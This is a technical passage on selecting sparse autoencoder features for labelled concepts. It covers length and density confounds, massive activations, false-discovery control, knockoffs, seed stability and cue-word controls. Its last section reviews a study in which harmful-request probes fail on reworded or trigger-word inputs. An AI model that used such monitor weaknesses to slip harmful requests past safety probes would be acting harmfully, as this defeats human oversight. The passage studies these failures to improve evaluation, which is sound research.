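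Deleting every dense feature could therefore remove the best candidates for labels such as "the model is unsure" or "this word is a noun". For a label like toxicity, dense features more often cause errors. Suppose a feature's activation rises by 0.2 with each token, and toxic comments average 40 tokens while harmless ones average 20. With mean pooling, the feature averages 4.1 on the toxic comments and 2.1 on the harmless ones. Its mean difference of 2.0 equals B's, even though it only tracks length.

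Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. A dense feature at the top of a ranking therefore needs a closer look, but density alone is not a reason to reject it.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first, have extremely large values in a handful of coordinates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) trained autoencoders on ten models and found that these values can put up to 99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction. The autoencoder has to reconstruct this direction, but many combinations of features can do it, and each training run finds a different one.

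They ranked features by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The problem largely disappeared when they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. For an existing dictionary, they suggest excluding from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. In the affected models, this excluded at most 4% of the active features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had counterparts.

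The effect on classification was much smaller. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 features for four tasks, including identifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles. With mean pooling, removing the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of eight models. With the last token only, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 61.8% in Pythia-160M and changed by at most 2.2 points in the other models. One reason is that the dominant direction carries little information about the labels. A classifier that used only this direction was 38–40% accurate, compared with about 35% for guessing.

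However, this result doesn't show that the mean difference ranks features reliably, because the 20 features were chosen by the mutual information between the label and whether a feature fires, which ignores strength. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3,000 on the first token and zero on the rest. Mean pooling gives it a score of 150 on a 20-token text and 75 on a 40-token text. If one class has shorter texts, this feature will probably rank first by mean difference.

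Leaving out the first token before pooling helps in some models. It reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stays at 99.7% because other tokens also have massive activations.

### Long texts make features look frequent

With maximum pooling, a feature counts as firing on a text if it fires on any of its tokens. If it fires independently on a share f of tokens, it fires on a text of n tokens with probability

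$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

| Share of tokens | 20-token texts | 200-token texts | 1,000-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 88% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A feature that fires on few tokens can still fire on most texts once its activations are pooled over each text. Suppose a feature for insults fires on every toxic comment and also fires by accident on 1% of other tokens. If these accidents are independent, the feature fires on about 18% of harmless 20-token comments, so the difference in its firing frequency between toxic and harmless comments is about 0.82. On 200-token comments, the difference falls to 0.13, even though the feature responds to insults just as well. Real features often fire on several tokens in a row, so they fire on fewer harmless comments than this calculation predicts.

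Unequal text lengths cause the opposite error, because an unrelated feature fires on more of the longer texts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses maximum pooling, ranks features by the difference in their firing frequency between task prompts and neutral prompts, and keeps the top 300. This ranking is reliable only if the two kinds of prompt are about the same length. Cutting all texts to the same length prevents this error.

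### Standardise, cut off or match?

Standardising is the easiest remedy, and it moves B from first place to last. But it doesn't remove confounds such as text length. If length has a standard deviation of 10 tokens within each class, the length feature's pooled activation has a standard deviation of 1.0. Its standardised difference is then 2.0, above A's 1.81.

A density cut-off removes every feature that fires on more than a chosen share of ordinary tokens. Ferrando and colleagues set theirs at 2%. Sun and colleagues counted dense features at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The number of features above 5% and 10% rises sharply in places within the first five layers of Gemma 2 2B, largely because of features that respond to parts of speech. The counts at 20% and 30% don't have these peaks, so a cut-off of 10% would remove many grammatical features that a cut-off of 20% would keep.

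How often the most frequent feature fires also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared hundreds of autoencoders. The most frequent feature fired on 60% of tokens in the typical autoencoder that keeps only the k largest activations, and on 99.8% in the typical one with a learned threshold for each feature, as in Google's autoencoders for Gemma 2.

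Any cut-off on firing frequency should use the frequency on ordinary text. A good toxicity feature fires on many texts in a labelled set that is half toxic, so a cut-off based on that set could remove it. Another option is to report the ordinary frequency without removing any features, as *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) does when it matches features to clusters of similar contexts. One feature fires on 93.3% of the contexts in its cluster but has a baseline frequency of 4.3%, which is good evidence that it is specific to the cluster.

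Matching compares a feature only with others that fire about as often. Zhang and Wang used it to test whether the features that contribute most to the total activation are harder to explain. A language model read a description of each feature and tried to rank three texts by the feature's activation. It did worse on the quarter of features with the largest contributions, but these also fire more often, which could have been the real cause. So the team paired each of them with a feature from the other three quarters that had a similar firing-frequency rank in the same dictionary. A limit called a caliper sets how far apart the two ranks may be:

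| Caliper | Pairs kept | Remaining difference in frequency | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 points |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 points |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 points |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 points |

The third column is a standardised difference. A narrower caliper makes the two groups more alike but leaves more features without a partner. The gap in accuracy didn't shrink, so frequency doesn't explain it. The team notes that the paired features can still differ in type. For example, one may track grammar and the other meaning.

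The same idea works for a labelled search. One can take as controls the 100 features closest to the selected feature in firing frequency, measured over both classes combined, and count how many score at least as high. If a dense feature scores 2.0 and 30 of its 100 controls score 2.0 or more, its score is unremarkable. Matching frequency on the positive examples alone would remove part of the difference that the search is meant to find.

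Matching features by frequency can also hide a real difference. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, compares the most and least stable features after matching them by frequency. The comparison found no difference because matching had put both groups in a high-frequency range where almost no feature was clearly interpretable. The team then divided the features into frequency bands and focused on the lower ones. In a labelled search, ranking within bands keeps the features that fire often in the results but prevents them from crowding out the rest.

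### Rare features can look perfect by luck

Suppose a feature is unrelated to toxicity and fires on only four comments in a labelled set that is half toxic. The chance that all four are toxic is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A dictionary with 10,000 such features would contain about 625 that fire only on toxic comments, each with a precision of 1 and an infinite frequency ratio.

| Texts on which each feature fires | Chance that all are positive | Expected number among 10,000 features |
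|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 625 |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 78 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

The problem is worse if most of the texts carry the concept. If 90% of the texts are toxic, about 6,600 of the 10,000 features that fire four times would fire only on toxic texts.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched features to labelled attributes in images and found inflated scores even for an untrained autoencoder. According to the paper, the scores are inflated because having more candidate features makes an accidental match more likely.

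A minimum count is the simplest protection. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) divides each of n images into 16 patches and keeps only features that fire on more than a share 20/n of all patches, which means more than 320 patches from more than 20 images. For a labelled set, the table suggests a minimum of 14 to 20 texts. This loses little with 1,000 texts per class, where C fires on 100. With 50 positives, C would fire on about five and fall below the minimum.

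A smoothed ratio lowers the scores of rare features without removing them. Adding 0.01 to both frequencies, as Ma and colleagues do, gives a feature that fires on 4 of 1,000 positives and no negatives a ratio of 0.014/0.010, or 1.4, compared with 11.0 for C. The same constant hardly helps with a small labelled set. With 20 texts per class, four positives are a frequency of 0.2, and the ratio is 21. If we instead add a fixed number to the counts, such as 10, four positives and no negatives give 14/10 whatever the size of the set.

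### Correcting for the number of candidates

Label permutation measures how high the best score would be if no feature were related to the label:

1. Keep the texts and their activations, but shuffle the labels among the texts.
2. Recompute the score of every feature and write down the highest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep only features whose real score exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

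If no feature is related to the label, there is then only about a 5% chance that any of them passes. The method accounts for the size of the dictionary and for correlations between features. With contrastive pairs, one should swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs instead of shuffling them over the whole set. The unsmoothed frequency ratio is unusable because, with 10,000 rare features, practically every shuffle produces at least one infinite ratio, so no feature can exceed the threshold.

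This is a strict standard for someone who wants a list of 50 features and can accept a few mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of mistakes in the list instead. It starts from a p-value for each feature, the probability of a score at least as high if the feature is unrelated to the label. We sort the M p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which

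$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{M}$$

and keep the first k features. With q = 0.1, at most 10% of the list should be false on average, provided that the tests are independent or positively related.

A feature that fires on only four comments, all toxic, has a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625. With 10,000 candidates and q = 0.1, it would pass only if at least 6,250 features had p-values that low. A feature that fires on only 17 comments, all toxic, has a p-value of 0.0000076 and passes on its own. If the p-values come from label permutation, 1,000 shuffles aren't enough for a feature to pass on its own, because the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001 and the threshold is 0.00001.

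Testing on held-out texts reduces the number of candidates. If the 625 lucky features each fire on four texts in a second labelled set, about 39 will again fire only on positives. That is still too many to accept without correcting for multiple tests, but the correction has to cover only 625 tests.

None of these methods protects against dense features with small shifts. With 1,000 texts per class, B's difference of 2.0 is more than seven times its standard error, so B passes any of these corrections. Correcting for the number of candidates only guards against chance differences, so B's shift could still come from a confound.

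### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs also limit the share of false discoveries, but they test each feature against an artificial copy of itself:

1. Treat each feature's activations on the labelled texts as a column of numbers, and generate an artificial column for each one without looking at the labels. Each artificial column must relate to all other columns just as the original does.
2. Give every original column j an importance Z_j and its copy an importance Z̃_j, using the same method for both.
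3. Compute W_j = |Z_j| − |Z̃_j|. If a feature says nothing about the label that the other features don't already say, its W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. For any threshold t, let N₊(t) be the number of features with W_j at or above t, and N₋(t) the number with W_j at or below −t. N₋(t) is an estimate of how many unrelated features have reached +t by luck. Find the smallest positive t that keeps the estimated share of false discoveries at or below q, and select the features that reach it:

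$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of 512 features. By the formula, at most 11 features had W below the negative threshold.

Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances as the features. The paper claims that the guarantee doesn't require normality, but this way of making copies does. One of the selected features fires on 5.2% of the sentences and has an average activation of 0.161. Its standard deviation must be at least 0.69, so its normally distributed copy is negative at least 41% of the time. The feature itself is never negative and is exactly zero on about 95% of the sentences. The copy is therefore easy to tell from the original, although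 the theory requires the two to be interchangeable. This makes the 10% limit an approximation of unknown accuracy.

This method relies on a trained classifier because its importance scores come from a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted to all 512 features and their copies. The absolute standardised difference could replace those scores, since the theory requires only an importance measure for which swapping a feature with its copy reverses the sign of W_j and changes nothing else. The copies would still need a more realistic distribution, with many exact zeros.

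Enkhbayar also tested only 512 of the dictionary's 32,768 features, those with the highest average activation, because estimating the covariances requires more texts than features. This selection favours features that fire often, and seven of the ten highest-ranked ones fire on more than half of the sentences. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the tested features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. But a feature that does carry such information can miss the threshold if the test is too weak to detect it. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences, so it doesn't show how well the selected features work on new sentences.

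### Would another autoencoder have the same feature?

Even a feature that passes every test on new texts might be an accident of how the autoencoder was trained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if the decoder direction of some feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features recurred in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

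Other studies found lower rates. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on their ten models, and 44–68% of the features recurred. They cite an earlier comparison by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30% of features recurred for Llama 3 8B.

Rare features are less likely to recur. In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable features, which almost never recurred, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, which nearly always did. The unstable features also tended to respond to simpler things: 39% of their descriptions mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for the stable features. To allow for the difference in frequency, the team deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

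The features most likely to look perfect by luck are therefore also the least likely to recur in another dictionary, but frequency doesn't reliably predict recurrence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features that rebuild the dominant direction fire almost only on a special token at the start of every text. They fire on few tokens, but with maximum pooling they fire on every text if that token is included, and only 3% of them recur.

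If a selected feature doesn't recur in another dictionary, the model may still represent the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries lie in largely the same subspace, but each dictionary divides that subspace differently. One dictionary could represent toxicity with three features and another with four, with no close match between the two sets. To check this, one could run the same labelled search in both dictionaries and compare the sums of Δ_i d_i over the selected features, which can point in similar directions even if the individual features don't.

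A reported match also needs a measure of how close it is, because some methods pair every feature with exactly one in the other dictionary, even if none is similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that pairings by encoder and by decoder can agree on most features while far fewer have closely aligned directions. Close directions don't guarantee equal effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched 2,560 pairs of features by direction in each of three settings with vision models, and 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs also had matching effects on the output.

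## Does a selected feature track the concept or particular words?

If a word is more common in the positive texts than in the negative ones, a feature that detects the word does well on every score based on activations. For example, language models that reason step by step often write "wait" before they correct themselves. A feature that fires on "wait" will separate reasoning from ordinary text, even if it fires just as strongly on "Please wait here". Permutation tests and false-discovery limits don't rule out such a feature, because its activations really do differ between the classes.

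### A word detector and a concept detector with the same score

Suppose "wait" occurs in 60% of 1,000 reasoning texts and in 5% of 1,000 ordinary texts. An invented word feature has an activation of 4 on every "wait". An invented revision feature has an activation of 4 on "wait" only where the writer abandons a plan, which happens in 90% of the reasoning texts that contain the word and in 10% of the ordinary ones. Neither fires on anything else. With maximum pooling, their scores are:

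| Score | Word feature | Revision feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 2.20 | 2.14 |
| Frequency difference | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Standardised difference | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Mean difference among texts that contain "wait" | 0 | 3.2 |

Only the last row tells them apart. The gap for the word feature disappears once we compare texts that all contain the word.

We can again split the mean difference into a frequency part and a strength part, this time using the share of texts that contain the word as the frequency and the feature's average activation on those texts as the strength. For the word feature, the frequency part is 2.2 and the strength part is 0. For the revision feature, they are 1.1 and 1.04, so word frequency accounts for about half of the mean difference even though the feature does respond to revision.

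### Why sparsity might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders tend to learn features for cue words rather than for the behaviour that goes with them. They model the activation vector on a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction v₁ stands for a cue such as "wait" and is the same in every reasoning text. The vector g stands for everything that differs between texts with equivalent reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It varies randomly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The model assumes a perfect dictionary W that contains exactly these k perpendicular directions, and chooses the feature activations z that minimise

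$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second term is the older kind of sparsity penalty. Here it shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue has one large coefficient, so it survives as a − λ/2. The variation has many small coefficients, and most of them vanish. According to the theorem, the expected squared length of what remains is at most

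$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where φ is the standard normal density. This falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.75. By the exact formula in the proof, the variation keeps 42% of its squared length if it is spread over 4 directions, 8% if over 25 and 0.2% if over 100. A second theorem covers autoencoders that keep only the K largest activations. With K = 10 and 1,000 directions, at most 17% of the variation survives.

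The result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If all reasoning texts shared a second direction besides the cue, the penalty would preserve that direction just as readily. The theorem shows how an autoencoder could keep "wait" and lose the reasoning, but not whether this happens in real models. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments and note that it leaves out training dynamics.

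### Inserting the words into ordinary text

Their definition of a genuine reasoning feature has three conditions. The feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases. And its activation must stay about the same when someone paraphrases the reasoning.

To find candidates, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 texts from a general web corpus and took the 100 features with the largest standardised differences. The reasoning texts came from one of two datasets, either difficult maths problems or general questions. The main experiments cover 14 configurations, pairing each of seven model layers with each dataset. Another eight configurations add three models and two other ranking scores. In the main configurations, the average standardised difference of the 100 candidates was between 0.68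 and 1.04.

Token injection tests the second condition:

1. Average the feature's activation over all occurrences of each token in the reasoning texts, and list the tokens with the highest averages.
2. Take 500 ordinary texts of 64 tokens and insert three tokens from the top ten.
3. Compute the standardised difference between the texts with and without the insertion.
4. Do this in eight ways, for example by putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing other words with them, or inserting two- and three-word sequences. Keep the largest result.

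A feature counts as token-driven if the result is at least 0.8, as partially token-driven from 0.5 and as weakly token-driven from 0.2, provided that the effect is statistically significant. Ma and colleagues call the rest context-dependent. The table shows the percentage of candidates with a large effect and with any effect of at least 0.2:

| Model and layer | Large effect, maths | Large effect, general | Any effect, maths | Any effect, general |
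|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | 54 | 47 | 79 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 33 | 45 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | 38 | 29 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 58 | 46 | 90 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 47 | 90 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 39 | 89 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 25 | 77 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 | 26 | 83 | 67 |
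| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 8 | 6 | 46 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 | 1 | 56 | 43 |

According to the abstract, 45–90% of candidates activate after a few tokens are injected. This range covers the 14 main configurations, which are in the first seven rows. Across all 22 configurations, including the two with other ranking scores, the range is 43–96%.

### How much do the injection results show?

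The 45–90% range includes effects as small as 0.2. Only 23–66% of the candidates in the main configurations had large effects, as did 1–8% in the two Gemma 2 models. Of the 1,400 candidates in the main experiments, 74% had an effect of at least 0.2 and 44% had an effect of at least 0.8.

Keeping the best of eight methods adds little noise. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error is about 0.06, so an unaffected feature would reach 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time. But it makes the test lenient, because one effective method is enough. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for 70% of the features. The first few tokens of a text often have unusual activations, so inserting any words there could produce a difference from the untouched text. Inserting three random words at the start would show how much of the effect depends on the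 choice of words.

The size of the effect also depends on how common the words already are. Suppose two features each fire at a constant strength on one word and on nothing else. Inserting the word into every text gives a standardised difference of 6.2 if the word already occurs in 5% of ordinary texts, but only 0.47 if it occurs in 90% of them. The second feature would count as weakly token-driven although it is just as much a word detector as the first, so a weak effect can still come from a word detector. But the average effect in the main configurations was between 0.5 and 1.5, far below 6.2, so most candidates can't be clean detectors of rare words. They may already fire on many ordinary texts, or respond to the inserted words only in some contexts.

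For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, Ma and colleagues report that injection raises activations on ordinary text to the level of reasoning text. The average over the candidate features rose to 550, compared with 558 on reasoning text, which closes 94% of the gap. But a few very strong features dominate that average. The median rose only to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, which closes 36% of the gap.

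Even a large effect doesn't show that a feature ignores the concept. Here are three invented features and the four possible combinations of word and concept:

| Text | Word feature | Concept feature | Mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "wait", no revision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wait" without revision | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Revision without "wait" | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Token injection compares the first two rows. Both the word feature and the mixed feature show an effect in this comparison, so distinguishing them requires the other two rows. The mixed feature carries information about revision that the word alone doesn't provide, but it doesn't meet the definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out genuine reasoning features. The results also don't rule out that a model spreads reasoning over many features or represents it nonlinearly.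 Their conclusions apply to single features selected by comparing activations.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. They tested up to 20 features per configuration. The model saw the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts with the activation on each token, and guessed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

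- ordinary text that fits the guess, which counts as a false positive if the feature reaches at least half of its highest activation on the reasoning texts;
- paraphrases of reasoning on which the feature fires strongly, which count as false negatives if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum.

The search ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature as genuine or not. It classified none of the 248 features in the main configurations as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also classified none of the 126 features from the other eight configurations as genuine.

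For example, feature 163 in Gemma 3 4B fires on reasoning such as "Then, I needed to describe how attention mechanisms address this". Gemini guessed that it detects a goal followed by steps, in sentences with "to", "first", "then" and "need". The feature also fired on directions for tourists who want to reach a ruined temple through the jungle, and it didn't fire when Gemini reworded the reasoning. This is good evidence that it isn't a feature for reasoning in general. However, the directions are also a plan with ordered steps, so the feature could still respond to planning. The result depends on whether such directions count as reasoning, and the model that wrote the text decided that.

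The false positives are strong evidence because half of the maximum is a demanding threshold. The false negatives are weaker evidence. If the dictionary splits reasoning among many narrow features, each will miss most paraphrases. A paraphrase can also turn deliberation into a report. One begins "Initial thoughts focused on why AI finds humor difficult", which describes thinking that has already ended. An adaptive search for three failures of each kind might also succeed against a good classifier. Running the same search on a trained reasoning classifier, or on a feature with a well-established meaning, would show how meaningful a score of zero out of 248 is.

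The type of text may also have contributed. The reasoning texts were cut to 64 tokens, and reasoning traces often start with phrases such as "We are given" or "I need to figure out". Many of the rejected features responded to such openings. A contrast between longer passages from the middle of the traces could select other features.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both missing rows of the table more directly in *Beyond Token Scale*. They searched one layer of Qwen3.5-9B for features that track five relations, including planning and backtracking, and fixed the features and their cutoffs before testing. They then tested the features on passages that kept the relation but not its usual words, and on passages that kept the words but not the relation. The backtracking features from two autoencoders trained on single tokens detected fewer than 5% of the backtracking passages without cue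 words. The backtracking feature from an autoencoder trained on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens detected 66% of them, and mostly did not fire on passages that had only the words.

This supports the suspicion about ordinary autoencoders but also suggests that the problem isn't inherent in sparse features. One word has little influence on the average of a long passage, so the averaged autoencoder is less likely to learn a feature for it. In a random sample of 1,000 features from each dictionary, 34.8% of the averaged features had a stable meaning that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% in one of the token-level dictionaries. The 66% figure is for the relation that the paper highlights, and even there a third of the backtracking passages go undetected.

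### Features for a single word

The simplest word detectors are single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for them among 3.9 million features in six models. For each feature, they took the 20 entries with the highest activations and computed two numbers:

$$\text{gap ratio} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{\text{entries with the most frequent word}}{20}$$

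Here v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. A single-token feature must have a gap ratio of at least 0.3, so the second activation is at most 70% of the first. It must also have a purity of at least 0.6, meaning that at least 12 of the 20 entries are forms of the same word. That word must be complete, not a fragment. For example, a feature for "triangle" in GPT-2 has a gap ratio of 0.51 and a purity of 0.91, and also fires on "triangles" and "triangular".

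In GPT-2, 364 features met all three criteria, or 0.12% of the features across all 12 layers. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides the total for all layers by the number of features in one layer. The first layer contains 331 of the 364, which is 1.35% of that layer's features. If word fragments are allowed, 4,227 features qualify, so most single-token detectors respond to fragments, and a labelled search can select those detectors too.

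For their causal experiments, Cho and colleagues used another method, which compares each decoder direction with the vectors the model uses for its input tokens. It keeps a feature only if the feature is much closer to one token than to any other and this gap is among the top 1% in its layer, so it can't select more than about 1% of the features. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of the features in most of the dictionaries of the same size. These similar percentages probably reflect the limit more than they reflect the dictionaries.

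Single-token features seem to be rare, but they can still dominate a ranking. If one word is enough to predict the label, a search will rank that word's features highest. In GPT-2, 91% of single-token features are in the first layer, so choosing a middle layer avoids most of them. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the second method found them in every layer.

The team also tested whether the models use these features. At each position where a feature fires, they subtracted its contribution and measured the change in the logit of its word, the raw score from which the model computes the probability that this word comes next. Subtracting single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than subtracting other features of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers. But most effects were very small. In six of the seven combinations of model and dictionary, the median change was between −0.002 and −0.027,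 which lowers the odds of the word by about 0.2% to 2.7%. In the seventh, which used Llama 3.1 8B, the median was −0.37, which lowers the odds by 31%.

The effects also depend on the layer and the dictionary. With Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the average change was −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last. In the Llama-based models, the word stayed within twice its original rank after 96–98% of the deletions, compared with 62–71% in the Gemma 2 models. The paper attributes this to other features that make up for the loss.

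These results show that word features can be part of the model's processing rather than by-products of the autoencoder. A feature that affects the output may therefore still represent only a word.

A different SAE design could make features less likely to track particular words. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) adds a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction starts from the current token's vector, so the features only have to supply what the context adds. This removes much of the training pressure to learn single-token features. But the encoder still receives the whole activation, so a feature can still respond to a word or a group of related words.

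### Controls for particular words

The available controls exclude different explanations:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token-matched pairs | The feature only detects a word that both texts contain | It detects a phrase around the word |
| Stratifying by token | The gap comes only from how common certain words are | Words that occur in only one class |
| Paraphrase | The feature needs the original wording | The paraphrase changed the concept or contains other cue words |
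| Held-out vocabulary | The feature depends on the words used to select it | It detects a list of related words |
| Token concentration and entropy | The feature fires on only a few words | It detects a large vocabulary |
| Bag-of-words baseline | Word counts alone can predict the labels | Which features depend on those words |

**Token-matched pairs** put the same word in a text that expresses the concept and a text that doesn't. For revision, "Wait, that step is wrong" can be paired with "Please wait by the door". A feature that tracks the word "wait" fires on both texts, while a feature that tracks revision fires only on the first. A feature for "wait" followed by a comma would also fire only on the first, so the pairs should vary the punctuation and neighbouring words.

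**Stratifying by token** needs no new texts. For every token t that occurs in both classes, we compute the feature's average activation on it in the positives and in the negatives, then average the differences:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_t \omega_t\,(m_{it}^{+} - m_{it}^{-})}{\sum_t \omega_t}, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{n_t^{+}\, n_t^{-}}{n_t^{+} + n_t^{-}}$$

Here n_t⁺ and n_t⁻ are the numbers of occurrences in the two classes. The weight is small if either number is small, because the comparison is then noisy. A word that never occurs in the negatives gets a weight of zero, and this is often true of the strongest cue words. The share of the feature's activation that falls on words the comparison covers is therefore worth reporting. If that share is only 10%, we can conclude little from a difference near zero.

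**Paraphrasing** the positive examples tests whether a feature still activates when the concept appears without its usual words. The paraphrases need to be checked to confirm that they still express the concept, ideally by readers who don't know how the feature responded. They also need to be compared with paraphrases of the negatives, since rewriting a text can change a feature's activation for unrelated reasons.

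To test on **held-out vocabulary**, one selects features on texts with some cue words and checks them on texts with others. For example, one could select features on reasoning texts that use "wait" and check them on texts that revise a plan with "actually" or "on second thought" instead. A random split would leave the same cue words in both parts. A feature that passes might still respond to a list of expressions for changing one's mind rather than to the change itself. For some labels, such as insults, a feature that covers the whole list may be enough.

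**Token concentration and entropy** describe how a feature's activation is distributed over the vocabulary. Let q_it be the share of feature i's total activation that falls on token t, and T the number of different tokens. Then

$$C_i = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{top } 30} q_{it}, \qquad H_i = -\frac{1}{\ln T}\sum_t q_{it} \ln q_{it}$$

Ma and colleagues choose the top 30 tokens by average activation. In their main configurations, the average concentration was between 0.40 and 0.71, and 30–78% of the candidate features had more than half their activation on 30 tokens. Few of these features are likely to respond to a single token, but many depend on a small vocabulary. In Gemma 3 4B, concentration was lowest and entropy highest in the middle layers, which was one reason to search those layers.

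These numbers can't replace a test on chosen texts. The invented revision feature fires only on "wait", so its concentration is 1 and its entropy is 0, even though whether it fires depends on the context. A feature for formal vocabulary might spread its activation over 500 words and look abstract. The concentration and token injection results also differed in the experiments. The candidates for general questions were more concentrated than those for maths in all seven model layers, but fewer of them had large injection effects in six of the seven.

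**A bag-of-words baseline** is a classifier that sees only how often each word occurs in a text. If it predicts the labels almost perfectly, a feature's high accuracy on this labelled set is no evidence that the feature tracks the concept. Low baseline accuracy would be reassuring, although word order and punctuation could still reveal the label. We can also use the baseline to rank features, by grouping texts to which it assigns similar probabilities and scoring the features within each group. As with single tokens, this works only in groups that contain both classes.

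### Does a trained probe escape the confound?

A probe learns from the same labels, so it can also come to rely on a cue word. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes that separate harmful from harmless requests. On new examples from the datasets used for training, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short word sequences reached 84–100%, and usually more than 95%, so high accuracy on these datasets doesn't show whether the probes rely on particular words. On harmful requests from two other datasets, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%.

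The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the form of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these requests as harmless, but 83–100% when GPT-4o also rephrased them. The probes had apparently learned the typical form of a harmful request more than its content. They also classified as harmful 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes also depend on trigger words. But the Python question has the same form as "How to make a bomb", so form alone could explain some of these errors.

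One advantage of a probe over a simple ranking is that it can compare features with each other. In the "wait" example, 60 reasoning texts and 45 ordinary texts contain the word without a revision, so a text where only the word feature fires is almost as likely to be ordinary as reasoning. A logistic regression on the two features gives the revision feature a weight of 1.10 and the word feature 0.29, although their mean differences are nearly equal.

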